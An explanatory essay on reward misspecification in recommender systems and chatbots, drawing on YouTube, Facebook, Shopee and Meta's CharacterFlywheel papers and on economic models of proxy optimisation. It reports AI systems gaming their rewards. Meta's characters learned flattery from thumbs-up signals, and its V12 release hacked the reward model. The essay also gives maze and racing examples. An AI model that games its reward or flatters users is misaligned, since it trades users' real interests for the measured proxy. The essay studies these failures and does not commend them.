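# Reward misspecification in deployed reinforcement learning, and who decides what counts as success

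## What a reward function is and how it can fail the people it affects

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system tries out actions, receives a number after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to make the total as large as possible. The number is the reward, and the rule that calculates it from what the system observes is the reward function. Companies use reinforcement learning, and simpler methods that work much like it, to rank social media feeds, train chatbots, and set pay and prices. In each case somebody has to define success in a form that a computer can measure. What a company wants, such as a satisfied customer or a useful answer, is often hard to measure, so engineers substitute a proxy reward, a measurable quantity such as viewing time. Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the reward and the goal it stands for. Whether there is a mismatch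 depends on whose goal is meant, since the company, its users and everyone else may want different things from the same system.

### A video app choosing the next clip

Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, explain the vocabulary with an imaginary video app. A clip starts when the user opens the app. The user can swipe it away or watch to the end, and then another clip follows. The state is the information the app has when it chooses a clip, here the record of clips this user has watched or skipped. The action is the choice of the next clip, and the policy is the rule for choosing an action based on the state. An engineer could write a policy by hand, such as "show recent clips on the topic this user most often finishes", but it would soon bore people and would never reveal what else they like.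 With reinforcement learning, the engineer specifies a reward instead, and total viewing time is the natural candidate. The software then shows clips, records how long people watch, and shifts the policy toward choices that led to more viewing time, occasionally trying an unfamiliar topic to see how it does.

Two further settings fix how far ahead the system counts. The horizon is the number of future steps over which reward matters at all. The discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward a little more the later it arrives. The system looks for the policy π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

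J(π) = E[ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … + γᵀ·r_T ]

Here r₀ is the reward from the current clip, r₁ the reward from the next one, T the horizon, and E the average over all the ways a session might go when π picks the clips.

Changing γ can change which clip the app shows, even when the reward still measures the same thing. Suppose a user would watch clip A for 60 seconds and the clip after it for 20, or clip B for 40 seconds and the clip after it for 50. With γ at 0.5, A is worth 60 + 10 = 70 and B is worth 40 + 25 = 65, so the app shows A. With γ at 0.9, the totals are 78 and 85, so the app shows B.

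Google's engineers put something close to this set-up into YouTube. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2019) describes a recommender that chooses among millions of videos using a running summary of each user's history. The stated aim is each user's "long term satisfaction", but the reward is calculated from recorded activity. A recommended video that the user does not click gets a reward of zero, and rewards are summed over four to ten hours. Whether the viewer regrets the evening the next morning makes no difference to the total. The paper uses the discount factor to steady the training calculations, but it also determines how much the later part of a session counts.

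### Three places where the reward can sit

The video app's reward is a hand-written formula. Such a formula can be as short as "seconds watched", or it can combine several measurements, such as lane position and fuel use for a self-driving car.

Nobody can write such a formula for a good answer from a chatbot. Developers therefore ask people to rate or compare answers, train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those judgments, and use its output as the reward. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) also describes constitutional AI, a related method in which the model learns to choose outputs that fit a list of principles from the developer. A reward model's output is an indirect proxy for the quality of an answer, because it is a prediction of a rater's judgment. The rater can misjudge the answer, and the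 prediction can be wrong about the rater.

The launch metric is the figure a company uses to decide whether a new version goes live, and it sits outside the learning system. Companies often measure it with an A/B test, which serves the old version to one random group of users and the new version to another. *NEXT* (2026), a paper on a recommender that uses a vision-language model to reason about what a viewer might watch next, reports a typical test. Over several weeks on a short-video platform with about 100 million users, watch time rose by 0.53%, which the paper classifies as a gain in user satisfaction. The test found no statistically significant worsening in negative feedback, safety or response time. But the researchers hoped to raise watch time, while negative feedback only had to avoid getting detectably worse.

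Gilbert and colleagues call this way of deploying software "human-driven RL". Staff try a version, check its score, keep whichever version scored higher and try again. This is trial-and-error learning with people doing part of the work. Their argument is much the same whether a machine, an engineer or both choose which version to keep.

A product can use one measure as the model's reward and another to decide whether to launch a new version. In each of the YouTube tests, Chen and colleagues gave the old and new versions the same reward function and compared them chiefly by ViewTime, the time users spent watching. One change raised ViewTime by 0.85% while the number of videos viewed fell by 0.16%. An earlier change had left ViewTime statistically flat and raised the number of videos viewed by 0.53%, which the team took as a sign that users were "getting more enjoyment". Both results passed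 as good for users, although people watched slightly fewer videos in one test and more in the other. Neither metric records what users thought of the videos.

### Rankers that only predict

Much of what people call "the algorithm" on a social platform is supervised learning rather than reinforcement learning in the strict sense. A model learns from past examples to predict a label, such as how long a given user will watch a given clip. In 2022 Gilbert and colleagues described Twitter, YouTube, Facebook and Snapchat as matching content to users in this way. Even the YouTube recommender above was one of many components that proposed videos, which a separate model then ranked.

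Two recent papers from short-video companies fit this description. In *Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation* (2025), engineers used three watch-time predictors directly to rank videos, split traffic equally among them and the existing system, and compared active days, watch time and how often people skipped. In *Action-Aware Generative Sequence Modeling for Short Video Recommendation* (2026), engineers installed a better predictor, then manually raised the ranking scores of videos associated with both a follow and a like, on the theory that this combination signals a strong interest in the creator. Watch time rose by 0.10% and the interaction rate by 1.4%.

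The analysis of rewards also applies to such systems, for two reasons. First, someone has to decide to rank clips in the feed by predicted watch time, and from then on the product maximises predicted watch time. Second, the model changes its own future data, because users can only respond to what it shows them and their responses become the next round of training examples.

Chen and colleagues calculated how this loop affects a learner that doesn't correct for it. If item i gives reward rᵢ and the previous version showed it a share βᵢ of the time, the new version shows it with probability rᵢβᵢ divided by the sum of these products over all items. An item's past exposure therefore counts as heavily as its reward. They simulated ten items with rewards from 1 to 10 and a previous version that showed the worst ones most often. By their formula, the best and worst items finish with the same share,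 about 4.5% each. On YouTube, correcting for this bias nearly tripled the proportion of nominated videos from outside the top ranks.

People outside the company also respond to the model. Gilbert and colleagues give the example of video thumbnails, where a celebrity's face at first predicts clicks quite well. Once a recommender acts on that prediction, makers of poor videos add celebrity faces to their thumbnails, and the prediction becomes less accurate.

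The same researchers acknowledge one real difference between reinforcement learning and supervised ranking. A system with a long horizon can learn sequences of actions that change users in ways that yield more reward later. A method that treats each choice separately cannot plan such a sequence, and staff who turn its predictions into rankings may notice trouble and step in. Long-range steering that looks deliberate is therefore less likely in a supervised ranker, but a badly chosen proxy is still a problem. And because the model doesn't represent how people change, engineers have to correct the effects afterwards, for example with rules that force some novelty into a feed that has grown repetitive.

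### Missing the goal, or meeting it at others' expense

A reward is misspecified for the party that set it when it misses that party's goal. When it serves that party well but leaves other people worse off, the problem is a divergence of interests. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) makes nearly the same distinction between direct alignment, which is whether a system achieves its operator's goals, and social alignment, which is whether it suits the goals of society, counting everyone it affects.

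Korinek and Balwit's example of a direct failure is Ted, who builds software to screen résumés. Ted wants no racial bias, so he leaves race out of the training data, but the software uses names, addresses and schools that correlate with race and reproduces the bias in the data. Korinek and Balwit blame the implementation more than the choice of goal, but either way, agreement with the old data was a poor stand-in for what Ted wanted. Their example of a social failure is Mark, who builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network. He learns that it has sharply increased political polarisation, but he carries on. The system achieves Mark's goal but harms the public.

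They also give a second version of Mark's story, in which the polarisation dismays him. The model, the reward and the harm are the same, but the case now counts as a direct failure because Mark set too narrow a goal and overlooked something he cared about. The classification therefore depends on what Mark cares about, which is hard to establish from outside a company. If he is dismayed, he needs better measurement and has his own reasons to repair the reward, but if he is indifferent, he has no such reasons, and any change will probably have to come from law, social pressure or users leaving.

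The first failure resembles a problem economists know from contracts. *An Economy of AI Agents* compares specifying a reward to writing a contract between a principal, who delegates a task, and an agent, who carries it out. Such contracts are unavoidably incomplete. Korinek and Balwit note that the comparison is limited because an employer has to give incentives to an employee who already has her own aims, whereas a developer supplies the system's aim. An employee may also use common sense where her instructions have gaps, while a ranker that maximises viewing time will keep doing so in those cases.

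A divergence of interests may hurt users, workers whose pay the system sets, or people who never touch the product. An externality is a harm or benefit to people outside the exchange between company and user. Korinek and Balwit use the word more widely, for any effect on others that they have not agreed to and that nobody compensates, so they include a customer whom a system tricks into a purchase. They do not think every such effect is wrong. A company that improves its product takes customers from its rivals, and most societies allow that. Whether anyone should stop a divergence of interests therefore depends on a further judgment about which harms people may impose on one another, and people often disagree about that.

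Reward hacking means scoring high on the reward in a way that defeats its purpose, as when a software agent that earns reward for getting closer to the end of a maze learns to go around the maze. Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes a worse guide once people use it as a target, because others adapt to it. Researchers on "performative prediction" have since put the idea in mathematical form. Clickbait is the standard example. When predicted clicks came to dominate social media feeds, publishers wrote to attract clicks, and clicks became a poorer sign of valuable content. Both ideas leave open whose purpose has suffered. A feed that keeps people scrolling against their wishes defeats the users' purpose but may still produce the revenue the company needs.

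### The political economy of reinforcement learning

Political economy, applied to reinforcement learning, is the study of who sets the reward, who gains or loses from it, and who can object. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, introduced the term to the field. The Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing published his white paper on the subject, which used autonomous vehicles as its case. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a Berkeley research group where he was a fellow, announced the paper on 5 February 2021 in *Tom Gilbert Publishes Simons Institute White Paper*.

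In a chapter of his dissertation, *Modes of Deliberation in Machine Ethics*, Gilbert (2021) starts from the reward hypothesis, the claim that all intelligent behaviour amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. He defines the political economy of reinforcement learning as the science of finding that claim's limits in a given domain. He considers a self-driving car that reaches its destinations on time but sometimes runs over plastic and glass. The company could send the car down cleaner streets, which would lengthen passengers' trips. It could improve the cameras or toughen the chassis. Or it could get the city to clear the debris, and perhaps to move homeless people away from profitable routes. Each remedy implies a different idea of good driving and burdens different people, and optimisation cannot choose among them.

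Gilbert thought scale would make the problem worse. He predicted that a fleet covering a whole city would wear potholes into the roads it was routed along most often, and that its operator would in effect have decided how much of that damage the public should put up with. No such fleet existed when he wrote. His question about whom to trust with setting the bounds of such a system also applies to a feed.

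The PERLS Group (2021), whose initials stand for the political economy of reinforcement learning systems, says it grew out of a 2020 Simons Institute programme on the theory of reinforcement learning and a reading group that included people from law and public policy. On 14 December 2021 it held a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The organisers asked for papers on how to specify vague real-world tasks, who should oversee the resulting systems, and tools for democratic control. They received six submissions and accepted five, including papers on fairness in online marketplaces and collusion between algorithms.

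One of the speakers, the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, doubted that Gilbert's definition went far enough. In her slides, *Assumptions of Making Things Computable*, Hildebrandt (2021) treats the limits of the reward hypothesis as a scientific question and adds the political questions of who gets to decide and how they choose the proxies. She considers the choice of a proxy political and says that those who will "suffer the consequences" should take part in it. The Berkeley white paper followed in February 2022. It lists the risks of particular design choices and proposes Reward Reports, public documents in which designers would record what a system optimises and why.

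## How the reward in a deployed system is built, and who decides at each step

A large platform builds its proxy through a series of decisions. Engineers pick events to record, train models to predict some of them, and combine the predictions in a weighted sum. They decide how far into the future to count outcomes, train the system, test it on a sample of users, and release it if the launch metric goes up. Each choice limits the later ones, and different people may make them, so Hildebrandt's question of who gets to decide comes up several times for one product.

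In *The Reward Problem*, a Google DeepMind workshop paper, Mathewson (2024) argues that rewards have always come from people. Even in the board game Go, where a program earned +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the researchers had to choose a rule set that a computer could score, because rule sets disagree about a few rare final positions. Mathewson sees ethical questions in who designs a reward and who feels its effects, especially if the two groups do not overlap. On a platform with millions of users, few of the people affected by a reward help design it.

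### Recording events

A company can only base a system's reward on what its product records. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, considers Facebook's Horizon platform the clearest public account of how a company does this. Facebook used the platform to decide whether to send each candidate notification. For every decision, the platform stores the information available about the person, the possible actions, the action taken and its probability, and a list of business metrics.

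For notifications, those metrics covered people's activity and interactions, and the notifications sent. If a notification woke someone who glanced at it and went back to sleep, the log would record one notification and no interaction, the same as if the phone had been in a drawer. Facebook's engineers partly addressed this problem by adding a penalty for sending to the reward, which limited the number of notifications. Such a penalty is somebody's estimate of how much an interruption bothers people, because the log doesn't measure that.

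Engineers usually choose the events, and it is natural to start with what is easy to record. Clicks, replies and viewing time already pass through the company's servers. The company would have to ask users about regret or lost sleep, and Chen and colleagues point out that most users give explicit feedback on only a very small fraction of the items available.

A system's designers can also leave out events that the company has logged. Besides giving unclicked videos no reward, Chen and colleagues excluded them from YouTube's running summary of the user's history, reasoning that users had probably not noticed them. The system therefore treated someone who noticed a thumbnail, disliked it and scrolled on the same as someone who never saw it.

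### Predicting them

A feed must rank posts before the user reacts to them, so engineers train models to predict the reactions. *The Layout Is the Model* (2025), a paper on recommenders that predict sequences of items and actions, lists watch time, likes, purchase value and playing time as typical targets. For short videos, it lists expected watch time, the share of the clip the viewer watches, and other engagement such as comments and shares.

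The exact definition of the target affects which clips a system favours. If a viewer watches all of a 10-second clip and half of a 60-second one, the first scores higher on completion (1.0 to 0.5), but the second scores higher on watch time (30 seconds to 10). A company that ranks by completion will therefore tend to favour short clips, and one that ranks by watch time will tend to favour longer ones, even if both predict perfectly. Neither target distinguishes a viewer who enjoyed the clip from one who kept watching in disbelief.

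### Weighting and adding the predictions

The predictions then have to become one number. The simplest method is a weighted sum:

score = (like weight × predicted chance of a like) + (comment weight × predicted chance of a comment)

Suppose post A has a predicted like rate of 0.10 and a predicted comment rate of 0.01, while post B has rates of 0.05 and 0.03. If likes and comments both have a weight of 1, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.08, so A goes first. If a comment counts fifteen times as much as a like, A scores 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25 and B scores 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.50, so B goes first. B overtakes A once a comment is worth more than 2.5 likes. The company cannot find the right weight by improving its predictions, because the weight expresses how much it wants comments compared with likes. Facebook made such a decision in 2018, when it changed its feed to favour comments. A thankful comment counts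 the same as an abusive one unless someone trains another model to tell them apart and gives its output a weight too.

*OneRank* (2026) gives the formula behind a current system, the product ranker at the shopping platform Shopee:

score = a × P(click) × P(purchase after a click) × price + b × P(click) × advertising revenue + c × relevance

The first term stands for sales value, the second for advertising income, and the third for how well the product fits what the shopper was looking for. Shopee tunes a, b and c in production "to balance user experience and business objectives".

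An invented example shows how that tuning can change which of two lamps ranks first. A $20 lamp has a 10% chance of a click and a 10% chance of a purchase after the click. A $200 lamp has a 4% chance of a click and a 5% chance of a purchase after the click. With a set to 1 and the other terms left out, the cheap lamp scores 0.20 and the expensive one scores 0.40, although shoppers are five times as likely to buy the cheap one. If the cheap lamp also has a relevance of 0.9 and the expensive one 0.6, the cheap lamp ranks first again if c is above about 0.67. The formula has no term for returns.

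Facebook's notification platform stores metrics and calculates the reward during training, as the sum of each metric multiplied by a weight that engineers supply. Engineers can therefore easily try different priorities on existing logs, but only among things the company already records. If nobody logged whether people found the notifications useful, changing the weights can't add that to the reward.

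Experts often set the reward's weights by judgment, then adjust them after seeing what happens. Mathewson describes how people who knew the game Dota 2 well set the initial weights for OpenAI's system and changed them only a handful of times. Sony's team had more trouble with a racing game. Rewarded for progress around the track, the program learned to follow a fast opponent without risking a pass, so the designers added a reward for overtaking. They could find that fault by watching the car, but a platform's staff can't watch everyone's feed and depend on the same logs that supplied the reward.

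Some companies now automate part of the tuning. *AgenticRecTune* (2026) describes AI agents that propose settings, including the weights, for several stages of a recommender. Live A/B tests then compare the proposals with the existing production settings. In one stage, the agents' settings produced statistically significant gains on two engagement metrics and a diversity metric. The agents do tuning that engineers used to do by hand, but the company still sets the metrics used to evaluate their proposals.

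### Setting the horizon and training the system

The effect of the discount factor γ depends on how long a step lasts. Rawat describes two deployed systems that discount later rewards very differently. Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, trained a system to promote newly listed products with daily steps and a γ of 0.5, so a reward seven days later counts for 0.8% of an immediate one. Meta trained an automated bidder for advertisers with one-minute steps and a γ of 0.9998, so a reward seven days later, after 10,080 steps, still counts for about 13% of an immediate one. A system like Taobao's would give almost no weight to a buyer's disappointment with a product after ten days, even if somebody had logged it. Some video platforms now reward return visits on later days, which lengthens the horizon but still rewards only use of the product.

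The engineers who build the model usually choose these settings, and they may do so for reasons other than how much the future matters. YouTube, for example, used the discount factor to keep the calculations stable (see the previous section).

YouTube's recommender remains the best-known case of full reinforcement learning in a large feed. It could not experiment freely, because each trial meant showing a real video to a real person, so it learned from the logged choices of earlier recommenders. For each logged choice, the training rule pushes up the probability of recommending that video by an amount proportional to

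(π ÷ β) × K(1 − π)^(K−1) × R

Here π is the probability that the new policy picks the video, β is the estimated probability that the earlier recommenders picked it, R is the reward over the following hours, and K is the number of videos the policy draws for a page. The first factor corrects for the earlier recommenders having shown some videos more than others. The second accounts for YouTube recommending a page of videos at a time. With K at 16, the value used in production, the second factor multiplies the update for a video with a 1% chance of being the next pick by about 14. It shrinks the update to almost zero for a video with a 50% chance, because that video is nearly certain to appear on the page already.

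Chen and colleagues tried this in a simulation with one item worth 10, one worth 9 and eight worth 1. The policy put nearly all its probability on the best item without the second factor, but gave the second-best item a substantial share when the factor was included. The derivation assumes that a user interacts with at most one video on the page and that each video's value doesn't depend on the others. It therefore can't account for ten similar videos being worse together than any of them is alone.

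The engineers settled many of these details by their effect on ViewTime, so it influenced the policy even where it was not the reward. Setting K to 1 lowered ViewTime by 0.66%, and loosening a cap on the exposure correction lowered it by 0.52%. Adding training data from the 5% of users who received partly random suggestions raised it by 0.07%. The team ruled out one method on other grounds, because showing completely random videos to learn about them would probably have produced inappropriate recommendations.

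Rawat notes that the paper reports no explicit safeguards for safety, quality or diversity. He also finds no experiment that isolates the benefit of looking hours ahead, so the gains could have come from the changes in exposure alone. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) applies the same method to whole sessions, and its system also learns only from logged data.

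### Testing and releasing it

Before a new notification policy reaches users, Facebook's platform estimates the policy's value from old logs, using the stored probability of each past action. Promising policies then go to a fraction of users in an A/B test. Facebook reported that the new policy initially performed as well as the old system and improved as the platform retrained it daily on the data the policy generated.

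Staff must choose how long the test lasts and which figures count. The length acts as a second horizon, because a one-week test cannot detect a harm that takes six months to appear, however large γ is. The test also compares only users of the product, so if a feed leads people to quarrel with relatives who don't use it, those relatives are in neither group.

Product managers and executives typically make the final decision on the launch metric, and even when engineers publish the result, they may not disclose what the metric was. *Beyond Semantic IDs* (2026) reports a live test of a recommender that represents individual creators directly. Compared with the older production ranker, "overall consumption metric 1" rose by 0.05% and "product engagement metric" rose by 0.66%, which was borderline statistically significant. The paper does not explain what either metric measures. The engagement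 metrics in *AgenticRecTune* have equally uninformative names.

### Meta's CharacterFlywheel

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) documents nearly the whole process for one product. Meta lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and the web. Between early 2024 and spring 2025, the team built fifteen versions of the model behind these characters, starting from Meta's Llama 3.1. It tested the first seven before the public launch in July 2024 and deployed the other eight afterwards.

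The paper's stated goal is to increase engagement "breadth" and "depth". Breadth is the average share of days in the test on which a user engaged. Depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at least once, and an appendix suggests that this amount is the number of messages sent. Depth can rise when a less active user stops engaging. If four users send 0, 2, 8 and 20 messages in a week, depth is 30 ÷ 3 = 10. If the user who sent two messages sends none, depth rises to 28 ÷ 2 = 14. Breadth would fall in that case, so it is safer to use both measures than either alone. But neither distinguishes someone enjoying a story from someone who can't put the phone down, if both send twenty messages.

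#### The reward model and the annotators

A training algorithm cannot maximise next week's engagement directly, so Meta needed a stand-in that could score a single reply. The main one was a model of annotators' preferences. Trained annotators read a character's description and a conversation, then chose the more engaging of two replies. They also marked replies that repeated stock phrases or refused harmless requests, and rewrote poor ones. The reward model gives each reply a score r and predicts the annotator's choice as

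P(annotator prefers reply 1) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If reply 1 scores one point higher, the predicted chance that the annotator prefers it is 73%. These scores then served as the reward in RLHF. The chatbot therefore learned from a prediction of an annotator's opinion about what would engage a user, two steps away from the engagement Meta wanted.

Both steps lose information. In one experiment, Meta had three annotators judge the same pairs of replies. Reward models that scored replies one at a time matched a randomly chosen annotator's answer about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, the figure was about 71%. The reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on data up to late September 2024 predicted the preferences in October's batch of live chats 50.3% of the time, no better than chance. The team then collected new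 judgments and retrained for each round.

#### The signals that misled

Meta also trained models to predict whether users themselves would continue the conversation within ten minutes, react with a heart, thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or write feedback. Continuing within ten minutes was meant to indicate that the reply was satisfying. By that definition, a reply that gave a user everything they needed would count as unsatisfying if the user then ended the conversation.

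These models turned out to be unsafe targets for reinforcement learning. Users usually saved their thumbs-up for the final answer and seldom gave one to a clarifying question, so the model favoured wordy answers over questions that might have helped. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when the character thanked them or wished them good night, and the model learned to reward flattery. Nie and colleagues compare this with the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT after its GPT-4o update. The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed between romantic role play and image requests, so a model could score well by recognising the type of conversation without evaluating the reply. Users' mood from earlier in the chat also affected the score for the latest message.

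In the end the team kept two of the signals, continuation and thumbs-up, in a smaller role. For each sampled user message, candidate models wrote several replies, the two signals helped to rank them, and Meta used the best-scoring ones as training examples. The reward for reinforcement learning came from the preference model instead. That stage had a very short horizon because it optimised only the next reply, taking the conversation so far as fixed.

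Correcting the reward did not always correct the behaviour. The team removed emojis from the text before scoring it so that the reward model could not favour them, but the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation, so the team also began to clean the training conversations.

#### Eight releases and one failure

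Each new version went through a seven-day A/B test, typically with 10% of traffic in each group. The results below show the change in engagement compared with the model then in use. The win rate is how often the reward model scored the new version's reply above the old version's, measured separately on conversations from the public and from internal testers.

| Version | Released | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, public | Win rate, internal |
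|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | Aug 2024 | −0.38% | +3.52% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| V9 | Sep 2024 | +1.73% | +1.38% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| V10 | Sep 2024 | +2.09% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11 | Oct 2024 | +4.47% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12 | Nov 2024 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13 | Jan 2025 | +2.12% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| V14 | Feb 2025 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| V15 | Mar 2025 | +0.41% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

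Six of the eight deployed models gained in both breadth and depth, according to the detailed figures from Nie and colleagues. They report that seven did, but V8 lost a little breadth and V12 lost depth. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. In four versions (V10, V11, V13 and V14), both gains were statistically significant. This is still a strong record for a process that aims at engagement through such a noisy proxy.

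The team also used this measure to make decisions about method. It switched to a different reinforcement learning algorithm because the new one raised breadth by 1.52% in a test. The team also let characters send pictures on request, which added 1.7%, and then let them send pictures without being asked. Breadth rose a further 2.1% with that last release, although the release also contained other improvements.

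V12 is a documented case of reward hacking in a publicly released product. The reward model scored it as the biggest improvement so far on public conversations, but real users sent fewer messages. On internal conversations, the reward model scored V12 below its predecessor more often than above it. The team concluded that training had pushed the chatbot toward replies that the reward model could not score reliably, and set a rule that win rates should stay below 65% and ideally near 60%.

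Nie and colleagues write that the next three versions followed this rule, but V14 reached 68.1% on conversations from the public and had the largest breadth gain of any version. V11, released just before the failure, was also above 65% and did very well. A single bad release is weak evidence for an exact limit. The gap between the two win rates looks like a better warning sign, since it was 27 points for V12 and no more than 11 for any other version.

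V12 was misspecified from Meta's point of view because its high reward did not bring more engagement. Meta noticed and repaired this failure because engagement was the company's own target. The test could not show whether any of the successful versions served Meta at the expense of its users.

#### The safety limits and the missing measurement

Safety relies mainly on filters outside the reward. Automatic classifiers screen new characters, users' messages and the chatbot's replies. Characters that fail any required rule do not go public, and staff review doubtful cases. Before release, a new model must pass automated checks and a review by red-teamers, who try to provoke bad behaviour. The training data also includes safety examples. Within those limits, the system can be optimised for engagement. The paper's full list of results includes how often the chatbot wrongly refused harmless requests,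 but not how often it produced unsafe replies.

Annotators, vendors, user researchers and content specialists gave feedback on the model under Meta's guidelines. Product managers provided "product vision and guidance", according to the acknowledgements. Users who chatted with the characters contributed through their logged behaviour and any feedback they chose to leave.

Nie and colleagues describe the product as centred on entertainment, social connection and well-being, and they cite other researchers' work on AI companions and loneliness. But they report no measure of users' well-being, such as whether people felt less lonely after a week with the characters, saw less of their friends or wished they had spent less time chatting. A version that made people lonelier would still have counted as a success in the A/B tests if they sent more messages. The closest figure in the paper is the share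 of the chatbot's replies with a positive tone, which rose from 47.3% in V1 to 63.0% in V8.

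## Why maximising a proxy can leave people worse off

Meta's tests of its AI characters counted messages but did not measure loneliness. That omission would be harmless if longer chats made people less lonely or had no effect on loneliness. Economists and computer scientists have used small mathematical models to work out when pursuing a proxy does harm. In each model, the researcher writes down a "true" goal and compares it with the proxy. On a real platform, the true goal could be the company's, the users' or the public's, and the mathematics would be the same.

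### Leaving out something that shares the same budget

Suppose someone has ten free hours in a weekend and spends x₁ of them on a video app and x₂ with friends. Let their welfare be √x₁ + √x₂, so that each extra hour of either activity adds less than the last. The app's proxy measures only x₁.

| Hours on the app (the proxy) | Hours with friends | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
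| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

If a company increased viewing time on its app from two hours to five, users' welfare would rise too, and a survey of users during that period would make viewing time look like a good proxy. After five hours, welfare falls, slowly at first and then steeply. The proxy still rises by one for every extra hour, so it doesn't show the decline.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this. A person gives a machine an objective that includes only some of the things the person values. Everything the person values draws on a limited resource, and the machine keeps raising the objective as far as it can. If the process settles, everything the objective omits ends up at its lowest possible level, as time with friends does at ten hours.

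That alone doesn't make the person worse off, because the gains elsewhere could be worth it. If welfare were 2x₁ + x₂, for example, ten hours on the app would be the best possible weekend. The person is certain to end up worse off when every valued thing has diminishing returns for the resource it uses and something the objective omits can fall far enough. The proof for this case also assumes that the separate benefits add up, as do the separate demands on the resource. How much the person can lose depends on how low the omitted things can go. In the weekend example, welfare stops falling at 3.16 because nobody can spend less than zero hours with friends.

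Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a content feed. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and screen space. The feed starts out chronological or random, with plenty of diversity and well-being. The researchers tried every pair as the proxy, and each time the total of all four amounts eventually fell below its starting value. If no amount can go below zero, an even split gives 5 of each and a total of 20, while putting everything into revenue and engagement quality gives about 7.1 of each and a total of 14.1.

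These numbers are illustrative, and nobody measured them on a platform. They also describe a designer who wants community well-being as well as revenue.

Adding a reward for a useful intermediate step can also go badly, even if the reward is small. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), a system receives a large reward for reaching its real goal and one-twentieth as much for an intermediate step. After reaching the goal, it has to spend a long time in a state that earns little. A hypothetical dating app might earn 100 points when two users form a relationship, after which they don't open the app for about 100 days, and 5 points for each day of promising conversation. Matching people successfully then earns about 1 point a day, while keeping them in promising conversations that never become relationships earns 5. A system that maximises its points would therefore avoid creating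 relationships, even though the designer valued a relationship twenty times as highly as a day of conversation.

### Rewarding the measurable part of a job

Economists studied the same problem in employment long before engineers encountered it in software. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. The paper also mentions a South Carolina teacher who in 1989 gave her students answers to the statewide test to improve her own rating.

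In the model, the teacher divides effort between basic skills, which the school can measure, and higher-order thinking, which it can't. If measurement error and the teacher's dislike of risk play no part, the best bonus per unit of measured effort is

bonus = B₁ − B₂ × d

Here B₁ is the value of a little more effort on basic skills, B₂ is the value of a little more effort on thinking skills, and d is how much effort on thinking skills each extra unit of effort on basic skills displaces. Suppose B₁ and B₂ are both 1. If the two kinds of teaching don't interfere, d is 0 and the bonus should be 1. If every two hours of drilling displace one hour of discussion, d is 0.5 and the bonus should be 0.5. If each hour of drilling displaces an hour of discussion, d is 1 and the school should pay no bonus. If teaching children to read makes it easier to teach them to think, d is negative, and at −0.5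 the bonus should be 1.5.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that a fixed wage can be best even when the employer has a good measure of part of the work. In their example, a homeowner can check whether a builder finishes on time but can't measure how carefully the builder works. If a careless job is worth nothing however quickly the builder finishes it, the homeowner shouldn't pay extra for speed. The model assumes that people are willing to work up to a point without a bonus, so the builder will still do some careful work.

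*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) also compares AI rewards with contracts, but a fixed wage is a poor model for training AI. A builder without a bonus still has habits, pride and a reputation, whereas a ranker trained without a reward has nothing to learn from. A designer can instead optimise the proxy less strongly, or follow another of Holmstrom and Milgrom's suggestions and assign easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another. For example, a platform might let software rank ordinary videos while editors with no engagement target handle news.

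In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply the employment model to trained AI systems. They assume that a system acts partly on its evaluation and partly on the developer's real goal, and they prove that it will put too little effort into anything the evaluation doesn't cover. In the weekend example, if the evaluation covers only app time and has as much influence as the real goal, their formula gives app time a weight of 1 and time with friends a weight of 0.5. The system then chooses eight hours on the app and two with friends.

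Wang and Huang call this reward hacking and argue that no training method can remove it. However, their theorem compares the outcome with the best possible one, which is a demanding standard. Eight hours on the app gives a welfare score of 4.24, below the best possible 4.47 but the same as the two hours the person started with.

Their argument about software tools is more worrying for current systems. An AI agent can misuse a single tool or a combination of two. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and twenty make 190. If a fixed fraction of these pairs interact, a developer who doubles the testing budget whenever the number of tools doubles will cover a shrinking share of what can go wrong.

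### Whether any proxy is completely safe

A designer might hope to find a simplified reward that can never mislead. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call such a proxy unhackable, meaning that no change of policy can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward.

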